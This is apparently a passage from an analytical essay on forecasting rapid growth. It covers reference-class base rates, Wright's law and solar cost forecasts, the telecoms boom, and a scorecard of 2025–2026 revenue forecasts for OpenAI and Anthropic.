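The shares for doubling must be smaller still. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) applies the same method to OpenAI, which had projected that its sales would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108 per cent a year. Among 18,897 five-year periods for American public companies that started with sales of $2–5 billion, none had growth that fast.

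An event can have a probability above zero even if it never occurs in the sample. A common rule of thumb estimates the upper limit of that probability by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which here gives 0.02 per cent. But the 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, many of which appear repeatedly. Counting each company once raises the limit to 0.13 per cent. That is still tiny, but the sample is weaker evidence about extreme growth than its size suggests.

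The main argument for using a reference class is that people who study a single case in detail tend to be too optimistic about it. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment in which private equity investors forecast a return of almost 30 per cent on a current deal, then recalled returns of about 20 per cent on similar past deals. Over 80 per cent of those whose forecasts were higher than the returns they recalled lowered them when given the chance. The experiment shows that the comparison changed their forecasts, but not that it made them more accurate.

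Whether the base rate applies to a particular company depends on why growth slows with size. In the rising-ceiling example, growth depends on N/M, the share of the ceiling already reached, not on N itself. For products that hardly change, a large company has usually reached much of its market, so size is a good stand-in for N/M and the base rate is sound. When b is 1, N/M stays at 10 per cent however large the company gets, so its size doesn't help predict its growth. When b is 0.5, size still predicts a slowdown, but a much later one than with a fixed ceiling. Strong feedback can therefore take a company out of the reference class, because its size no longer indicates how saturated its market is.

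Past exceptions show that large companies can grow fast for other reasons. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for American companies that more than doubled their revenue in a year, starting from above $10 billion, and found three. Gilead Sciences did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy did it in 2022 when natural gas prices spiked. Revenue at both companies levelled off and then fell within two years. Sales did not improve the product in either case, and a drug that cures its patients reduces demand for itself. The third company, the chipmaker Nvidia, doubled its revenue twice. The search relied largely on queries to AI models with manual spot checks, so it may have missed other examples.

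Base rates can also be too pessimistic about an unusual company. In 2015 Elon Musk hoped that Tesla's sales, then about $6 billion a year, would grow by 50 per cent a year for a decade. Mauboussin and colleagues found that no company of that size had managed even 45 per cent, and only 0.2 per cent had managed 30–35 per cent. By Epoch AI's count, Tesla's sales later grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in seven years, or roughly 39 per cent a year. Musk's target was too high, but a forecast based on the typical growth of companies that size would have been much further off.

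The reference class already contains companies with feedback loops, which is a good reason not to exempt AI companies from its base rate. Google's search engine has long learned from its users' clicks, and Google's revenue went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years. By Epoch AI's count, it then took ten years to reach $100 billion. A company therefore needs a feedback loop considerably stronger than Google's to justify an exemption.

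The company's own results can gradually show whether it has a strong feedback loop. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend starting from the base rate and revising it as results come in. Suppose a forecaster gives a company one chance in 1,000 of having a loop strong enough to sustain very fast growth, and that such a company has a 50 per cent chance of doubling in any year, compared with 1 per cent for an ordinary company. One doubling raises the probability of a strong loop to about 5 per cent, a second to 71 per cent and a third to 99 per cent. These probabilities are too high, because a company that has just doubled for an ordinary reason, such as a hit product, is more likely than most to double again. Even so, a few years of results can outweigh a very low base rate.

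Anthropic's growth has already exceeded the historical record. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure) rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. That alone doesn't prove that feedback caused the growth. Some of it may have come from overtaking OpenAI, which is why You and Bye also look at the two companies' combined revenue. Some may also belong to a single large S-curve for coding agents.

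Even a very strong feedback loop can keep a company or industry out of the reference class only for a limited time. You and Bye calculate that if leading AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Well before then, either growth would have to slow or AI would have to make the world economy grow much faster.

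## What happened with earlier technologies that became cheaper as they spread?

The made-up product in the last section had a feedback loop of known strength. For real manufactured goods, forecasters can estimate part of the loop's strength from yearly records of cost and production, some of which go back decades. They can also backtest a forecasting method, which means testing it on past data using only what forecasters knew at each date.

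### Two rules for forecasting cost

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Wright's law is

c = c₀ (z/z₀)^−w

where z is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of one unit, and z₀ and c₀ are their starting values. The exponent −w is the elasticity of cost with respect to cumulative production. The percentage fall per doubling, or learning rate, is 1 − 2^−w, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it.

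If cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, then 2^−w = 0.8, so the exponent is about −0.32. A product that costs $100 after 1,000 units will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and about $11 after a million. Halving the cost takes 8.6 times as much cumulative production. Many products have learning rates far from 20 per cent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives estimated exponents that imply rates of about 5 per cent for wind turbines, 15 per cent for beer, 23 per cent for solar modules and 45 per cent for transistors.

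The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of components on a computer chip. In the general form, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

c = c₀ e^(−ht)

Here h is the rate of decline and t is time. Cost falls over time regardless of how much anyone produces, so this rule has no feedback from use.

When production grows exponentially, the two rules are impossible to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, then z = z₀ e^(gt), and so t = ln(z/z₀)/g. Putting that into Moore's law gives

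c = c₀ (z/z₀)^(−h/g)

which is Wright's law with w equal to h/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and solar modules illustrate it well. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, which cover 41 years, the price fell at a rate of 0.121 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.318. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.38, which is also their direct estimate of w.

Uneven growth in production doesn't help much, because adding up past production smooths out the fluctuations. A formula derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that if production grows by about 10 per cent a year on average, and that rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. Cumulative production therefore stays very close to a steady trend over time.

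### How well the rules have forecast cost

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting costs, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For every possible starting date, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast costs in later years.

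Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on yearly production, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. This suggests past production matters as well as current scale. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. In their data, time and cumulative production move together too closely for a formula to separate their effects.

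Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Errors also grew with the forecast horizon, with the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rising by about 2.5 per cent a year. For example, using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

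Later work derived the size of the error in advance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a downward trend, and tested the idea on 53 technologies. Lafond and colleagues then extended the approach to Wright's law, using 51 of them. If cumulative production grows steadily, the variance of the forecast error is

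σ² (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from shocks that have not yet happened. The τ²/m term comes from a mistaken estimate of the trend, which throws the forecast further off every year.

For solar modules, σ is about 0.145. The table shows the factor by which actual cost would typically end up above or below the forecast (at one standard deviation).

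| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 40 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

These figures are slightly too small because shocks in neighbouring years tend to be similar. With an allowance for this, the theory predicted errors about as large as those in the backtests. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that such tests now cover roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, and that the predicted and actual errors match at every horizon up to 20 years.

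This is a good record, but a working forecaster could not expect to match it, partly because the test data come largely from published experience curves, which favour successful products. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a strong sample bias. The sales histories behind the Bass model also favour successful products.

The tests of Wright's law used the actual production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well, which matters for a technology with feedback because production depends partly on cost. The backtests therefore support using Wright's law to estimate cost from production, but they don't test a forecast of the whole loop. Way and colleagues avoid forecasting the loop because small errors can quickly grow when a model alternates between predicting cost and deployment. Instead, they set out three scenarios for how fast the world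 installs clean energy and forecast costs within each. Even with deployment fixed in the fastest scenario, their 95 per cent range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

### Why solar forecasts were too low

Many energy models include the feedback loop. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the UN's climate reports, often use Wright's law to calculate costs and use those costs to calculate how much of each technology is built. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 per cent, compared with an actual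 fall of 80 per cent.

The modellers had limited the feedback. When a model includes Wright's law, its cheapest plan can involve building a technology impossibly fast, so modellers cap how fast the technology can spread and set a floor below which its cost can't fall. Way and colleagues found that actual solar costs had repeatedly dropped below these floors, and they know of no evidence to support them. They agree that deployment must have some speed limit, but nobody knows what it is, and every such limit pushes the projection towards higher costs and slower growth.

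The best-known underestimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In early 2016, the IEA projected that the world would add about 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year and that growth would level off from 2017, according to ScienceAlert. The world added 98.9 GW in 2017, according to an estimate in DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). In the main scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook, yearly additions fell to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 664 GW in 2025, when that decline should have been well under way, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

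In a pv magazine summary of their study, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report that nearly all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 underestimated solar. In the most ambitious scenario, a path to net-zero emissions published in 2022, yearly additions peaked at 657 GW in 2040. The 664 GW for 2025 is already above that. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts new renewable capacity in 2025 at 800 GW, with solar making up more than three-quarters and wind 20 per cent. That implies between 600 and 640 GW of solar, just short of the peak the scenario placed in 2040.

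The IEA presents these projections as scenarios of what would follow from certain policies, not as forecasts. AEI's *Hits and Misses* accepts the distinction but argues that a scenario still has to be plausible to be useful in practice. The outlooks were much more accurate for quantities that change slowly. Lopez and colleagues judge the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, and Way and colleagues say the IEA's projections are better for mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

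Each year, the IEA's main scenario for solar began from the latest installation figures and then held yearly additions roughly flat. Scenarios with stronger policies had more solar, so Jonathan Koomey infers in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of growth, and perhaps the only one, and assumed that yearly additions would stop growing if policy stayed the same.

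Under Wright's law, a projection of flat annual solar additions implies that the price of solar could roughly halve without annual purchases rising. The world had 402 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would multiply that total by six, or about 2.6 doublings. At the learning rates of 20 to 25 per cent that Koomey cites, the cost would fall by 44 to 52 per cent.

The IEA had reason to think policy was important, because Bunea and colleagues attribute the surges in solar adoption after 2007 largely to policy, and those surges seldom lasted. But subsidized purchases in one country can also make panels cheaper for later buyers everywhere, which a policy-only view leaves out.

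Cost assumptions also contributed to the IEA's low forecasts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes the researcher Auke Hoekstra, who found that the IEA's 2004 outlook assumed a capital cost for 2030 about ten times the actual cost in 2016. Hoekstra remarks that this still leaves unexplained why the IEA expected prices to fall so slowly. When adoption and cost affect each other, an error in forecasting one worsens the error in forecasting the other. Had the world added only 100 GW of solar a year after 2017, it would have had about 1,200 GW by the end of 2025 instead of roughly 3,000. By Wright's law, that shortfall alone would have left the cost 35 to 45 per cent higher.

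Koomey also suspects that the IEA's model contains hidden limits on how much solar a power grid can take. In 1999 he and his colleagues found three layers of such limits in the US government's energy model, which kept out wind power even when the researchers assumed high carbon taxes. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that Greenpeace's projections were also too low, so bias against solar cannot be the whole explanation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a comparison of expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws on six energy technologies. All of the methods tended to predict slower cost falls than occurred.

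More recent outlooks allow for much more growth. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, report that the 2025 edition has solar growing by 344 per cent by 2035 under stated policies. A forecaster who extended the old exponential trend now could forecast too much growth instead. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expects solar additions to drop by 8 per cent in 2026, to 612 GW, which would be the first fall in more than 20 years. It attributes the drop largely to China, where it expects a 24 per cent decline.

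### Does production lower cost, or does falling cost raise production?

So far, cost and cumulative production have only moved together. A fall in cost also leads people to buy more, and that alone could produce an experience curve. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. With every quantity as a yearly rate, and production and cumulative production growing equally fast, it comes down to two equations:

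fall in cost = a + w × growth in production

growth in production = d + e × fall in cost

Here a is improvement that would happen whatever anyone produced, w is the true effect of experience, d is the growth in demand at a constant price, and e is the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Solving the two together gives

fall in cost = (a + wd) / (1 − we)

growth in production = (d + ea) / (1 − we)

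A forecaster who plots cost against production measures the ratio of the rate of cost decline to the rate of production growth, (a + wd)/(d + ea), and may mistake it for w. Suppose that experience has no effect, so w is zero, while a and d are both 5 per cent and e is 1. Cost then falls by 5 per cent a year and production grows by 10 per cent. The measured exponent is 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29 per cent, although the true rate is zero.

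The loop makes cost fall faster by a factor of 1/(1 − we). With the learning rate and price elasticity from the rising-ceiling example, the product we is again about 0.39, so cost falls about 1.6 times as fast as it would if price had no effect on demand. Forecasters who overestimate w also overestimate how much the loop adds.

To find the true w, researchers need production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War came close to meeting this condition, because the US armed forces ordered what they needed for the battlefield. Output rose enormously, then levelled off and fell. Since it didn't follow a smooth exponential, researchers can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

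Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. If economies of scale had driven the labour savings, labour per car would have risen as production fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also mention a study that found productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped improving once production slowed, though they did not find that pattern across their own data.

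They assembled three sets of records and estimated the effects of experience and of a steady trend over time.

| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of experience, with the time trend included | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit: 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: 10 series for branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

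They conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The first two rows are stronger evidence than the third, where the effect of experience was not statistically significant once the time trend was included. The results also depend on estimates of how much each factory had made before the war, but no plausible estimate raised the time trend's share above about 70 per cent.

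The study counts as experience anything that grew along with a product's output, such as research on that product or new machinery, so it cannot isolate what workers learned on the job. It cites an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships, which found that new equipment explained much of the gain others had credited to learning. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, whereas solar manufacturers have gone through many designs, so the balance between experience and outside progress may well be different for solar.

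The balance affects a forecast only if production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose production of a product has been growing by 30 per cent a year and its cost has fallen by 20 per cent per doubling. The table shows how far cost would fall over the next ten years.

| Production from now on | If only time matters | If each explains half | If only production matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 57% | 48% | 36% |
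| Keeps growing by 30% a year | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Grows by 60% a year | 57% | 66% | 73% |

If the wartime result applies, Wright's law overstates how much a surge in demand would speed up the fall in costs and how much a slump would slow it. Moore's law understates both effects, because it assumes that demand doesn't affect costs.

### Nuclear power and the telecoms boom

More production doesn't always lower costs. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction has only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Carbon capture and storage has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

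The cost of nuclear power has gone up. In the 1970s nuclear energy grew about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have grown recently, so its adoption curve would have looked just as promising. A forecaster would have seen the problem in the cost records. Even in France, which built a large fleet of similar reactors, later plants cost more per unit of capacity than early ones. When costs rise as more plants are built, each round of building makes the next less attractive, so the feedback loop becomes a balancing one.

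Complexity may be part of the explanation. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite the idea that engineers improve a product by trial and error on its parts, which is harder when changing one part requires changing many others. Nuclear plants are an extreme case, and builders complete few of them, so they also get few chances to try again. But the causal problem applies here too, because safety rules became stricter over the same years, and costs might have risen however many plants anyone built.

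During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, the technology did improve, but forecasters exaggerated how fast its use was growing. Industry executives and a US government report repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman gathered what traffic data they could find and concluded that it was roughly doubling every year. Traffic had doubled about every 100 days only briefly, around 1995 and 1996.

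Traffic that doubled every 100 days would grow more than twelvefold in a year and almost 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold in three years if it doubled yearly. Telecoms companies raised huge sums to build networks for the traffic they expected, and much of the fibre they laid stayed unused for years. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, both went bankrupt in 2002, although accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse.

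Cost and demand did affect each other throughout. Way and colleagues put optical fibre among the fastest-improving technologies on record, at up to 40 or 50 per cent a year, and cheaper capacity surely encouraged more use. But traffic doubled every year, which was too slow to fill networks built for twelvefold growth. The forecasters could have avoided most of the error by measuring current traffic, even without a better theory of the feedback.

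## How accurate have forecasts of AI companies' revenue been?

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have mostly been too low, whereas forecasters during the telecoms boom expected too much growth. Two AI revenue forecasts for late 2026, however, now look too high. The low forecasts may have left out feedback, or they may have been too low for a simpler reason, such as a wrong starting figure.

### What the companies have earned

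Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made its accounts public in October 2026 before selling shares on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it tells investors. It expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue of $6.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 18 per cent, which implies about $5.7 billion for the first. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the third quarter's rise of almost 50 per cent to demand for newer models and business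 products.

| Revenue in 2026, in billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 |

### How run-rate revenue works

Most forecasts concern run-rate revenue. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, because 13 periods of 28 days make almost a year, and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. For example, usage fees of $5 billion over 28 days and subscriptions of $1.3 billion a month would give a run rate of about $81 billion.

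That was Anthropic's actual run rate on 31 October 2026, although its mix of usage and subscriptions may have differed. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates from the company's filings that the run rate was about $71 billion a month earlier. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters column from May that describes the same formula, so the spring and autumn figures should be comparable.

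When a company is growing fast, its run rate is well above its revenue for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, almost twice its revenue that year. OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion, and its revenue was $13 billion. A forecaster who confuses the two measures can therefore be wrong by almost a factor of two even if they predict growth correctly.

A run rate also depends heavily on one month's revenue. In its filing, Anthropic cautions that the figure can vary with holiday usage, may include fees from customers it later finds to have broken its rules, and has not been independently checked. Anthropic's figures are consistent with each other, though. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, which is between its run rates at the end of July ($65 billion) and September ($71 billion).

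Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable, because they account differently for sales through cloud platforms such as Amazon's. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the cloud provider, as You and Bye explain. If a customer spends $100 on models through a platform that keeps $40, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $60. This difference makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but it affects each company's growth rate only if the proportion of its sales made through cloud platforms changes.

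Reported figures for OpenAI's revenue can also turn out to be wrong. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that AI shares fell in early October on news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was well below what investors had believed. Until such an error is corrected, a forecast can look more or less accurate than it is.

### The companies' own projections

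Anthropic's revenue target for 2026 was far too low, even though a company knows its orders, prices and release plans and so should forecast better than an outsider. In December 2025, Understanding AI reported that Anthropic was aiming for revenue of $15 billion in 2026 and OpenAI for $30 billion. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave an 80 per cent chance that both would reach their targets. Anthropic passed its target by the end of June. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $22.4 billion by the end of September, and it needs another $7.6 billion, which is less than its third-quarter revenue.

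Companies have good reason to set targets they can beat, so targets aren't quite forecasts. But the projections they gave investors also implied slower growth than the trend. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2× in 2026, and Anthropic was projecting 4× or less after growing almost 12-fold the year before.

Anthropic's short-range projections were closer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* relays a report that the company projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. The run rate reached more than $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The run-rate projection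 is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy because the run rate had already reached $47 billion in May.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did better at predicting which company would have more revenue. According to Fortune (2026), he said in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. The accounting difference contributed to its lead, but Anthropic's reported revenue that quarter was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

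OpenAI's latest projection has been too high. Its revenue run rate at the end of November was $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) reports that this was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion.

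### Outside forecasters

The AI 2025 survey, run by the forecasting group Sage, collected predictions in late 2024 about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The one question about revenue, out of 11, asked for the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025, which turned out to be $30.5 billion. Respondents predicted about half that, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

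One respondent, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, has examined her own error on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted $17 billion by multiplying the survey's figure for the end of 2024, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected. A friend who looked into it told her that the true starting figure was closer to $6.4 billion. You and Bye's data support the higher figure, since they put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. If Cotra had applied the same growth multiple to $6.4 billion, she would have predicted about $24 billion, and the outcome would have been 1.3 times her forecast instead of 1.8 times. More than half of her error (on a logarithmic scale) therefore came from the starting figure rather than her growth estimate.

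Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion for the same three companies. She gives a 20 per cent chance that the figure will be below $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance that it will be above $300 billion. The range between those figures extends from a doubling of revenue to almost tenfold growth, so it is of little use for planning, though its width probably reflects how little anyone knew. She also describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

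*AI 2027*, a scenario that a team of researchers published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading company whose AI systems speed up its own AI research, and gives dated figures for that company's revenue. The team meant it as the single most likely course of events rather than a median forecast. The scenario put the company's revenue run rate at $18 billion at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's was about $20 billion. It put the figure at $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic's, by then the largest, was about $71 billion.

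The LEAP panel regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) about the future of AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies at the same date was $225 billion. He now thinks that may have been too high, although the outcome should still fall inside his range.

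In early 2026, Epoch AI made the simplest forecast by assuming that Anthropic's revenue run rate would keep growing 10× a year and OpenAI's 3.4× a year. On those trends, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for that date ran from February 2026 to April 2027, but it warned that the interval reflected only noise in the data.

You and Bye report that Anthropic's run rate more than tripled from $9 billion during the first quarter, and that the two companies' combined run rate was about $55 billion at the end of it. Each company's run rate must then have been around $27 or $28 billion, so Anthropic drew level at about the end of March. The crossing was inside the forecast's interval, but more than four months before its central date.

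Epoch AI's trend lines were more accurate as forecasts of each company's revenue later in the year. OpenAI's line, extended from a crossing in mid-August, gives $50 billion at the end of September, which is what the company reported. Anthropic's line gives $39 billion at the end of July and $57 billion at the end of September. Its actual revenue was 67 per cent above the line in July and 24 per cent above it in September, so it had risen far above its trend in the spring and the gap had then narrowed.

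### The scores

In the tables, a ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low. All figures are run rates unless marked otherwise.

| Forecasts that have come due | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey: three companies combined, December 2025 | Late 2024 | About half the outcome | $30.5 billion | About 2 |
| Cotra, in the same survey | December 2024 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 1.8 |
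| *AI 2027*: largest company, end of 2025 | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.1 |
| *AI 2027*: largest company, September 2026 | April 2025 | $38 billion | About $71 billion | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI's trend: Anthropic, end of September 2026 | Early 2026 | $57 billion | About $71 billion | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI's trend: OpenAI, end of September 2026 | Early 2026 | $50 billion | About $50 billion | 1.0 |
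| Anthropic: its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | Spring 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.1 |
| Anthropic: its run rate at the end of July 2026 | By June 2026 | Above $50 billion | Above $65 billion | About 1.3 |

It is too early to check the forecasts in the next table. The combined figure of $131 billion is the sum of Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October and about $50 billion for OpenAI.

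| Forecasts still open in early December 2026 | Made | Forecast | Latest figure | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: largest company, end of 2026 | April 2025 | $55 billion | $81 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic: its revenue in 2026 | By December 2025 | $15 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months | 2.2 |
| OpenAI: its revenue in 2026 | By December 2025 | $30 billion | $22.4 billion in nine months | 0.7, but likely to end near 1.2 |
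| LEAP superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | 2025–26 | $90 billion | $131 billion | 1.5 |
| Cotra: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | Around January 2026 | $110 billion (60 to 300) | $131 billion without xAI | 1.2 |
| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | 2025–26 | $225 billion | $131 billion for the largest two | 0.6 |
| OpenAI: its run rate in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 2026 | About $62 billion | $50 billion | 0.8 |

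OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate would have to rise by 72 per cent in November and December for the two companies alone to reach Todd's median forecast. It rose by 25 per cent in the three months before that.

Most of these forecasts were too low, but their errors aren't independent, because they all depend on the same two companies over the same two years. Anthropic's revenue surge in the spring of 2026 accounts for several of the largest errors. If coding agents had caught on a year later, many of the same forecasts might have been too high.

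### The slowdown and the rebound

Anthropic's run rate shows in more detail how its quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Average growth per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About 15% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | About 40% |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | About 18% |
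| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 4.5% |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% |

Revenue would grow by about 70 per cent over a year at September's pace and almost fivefold at October's. A forecaster would have had good reason on 1 October to think that the surge was over, and good reason a month later to doubt it. But a month is too short a period to put much weight on. Summer holidays may have held down usage in August, and Anthropic calculates its run rate from 28 days of sales, so a single strong month can raise it.

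OpenAI's growth, by contrast, was slow in the second quarter, fast in the third, and close to zero in October and November. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the third-quarter recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. When one company's growth speeds up as the other's slows, customers may be switching between them, so the combined figures are a better guide to demand for AI than either company's alone.

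The two companies' combined revenue grew by 75 per cent in the second quarter and 48 per cent in the third. If sustained for a year, the slower rate would still raise revenue almost fivefold, about as fast as their combined run rate grew in 2025.

The combined run rate suggests a sharper slowdown. It rose from $105 billion at the end of July to about $131 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4× a year. Quarterly revenue growth looks faster because it compares the average of one quarter with the average of the previous one, so the third-quarter figure largely reflects growth between mid-May and mid-August. Run rates are noisier but more recent, so growth has probably slowed a good deal since the summer.

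In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) calls the third-quarter slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. Anthropic warns in the filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. This warning is weak evidence of an imminent slowdown, because companies selling shares routinely list everything that could go wrong.

### Why were the forecasts too low?

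Leaving out feedback cannot be the only reason forecasters underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* is built around a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, yet its revenue figure for September 2026 was too low by almost half. The technology had not improved faster than the scenario assumed. AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote it, found that by early 2026 progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been only about 65 per cent as fast as they had expected, while revenue was slightly ahead. Similarly, Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were a little too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Both underestimated how much customers would pay for AI of a given quality. Todd's forecasts of capabilities, by contrast, were mostly too low.

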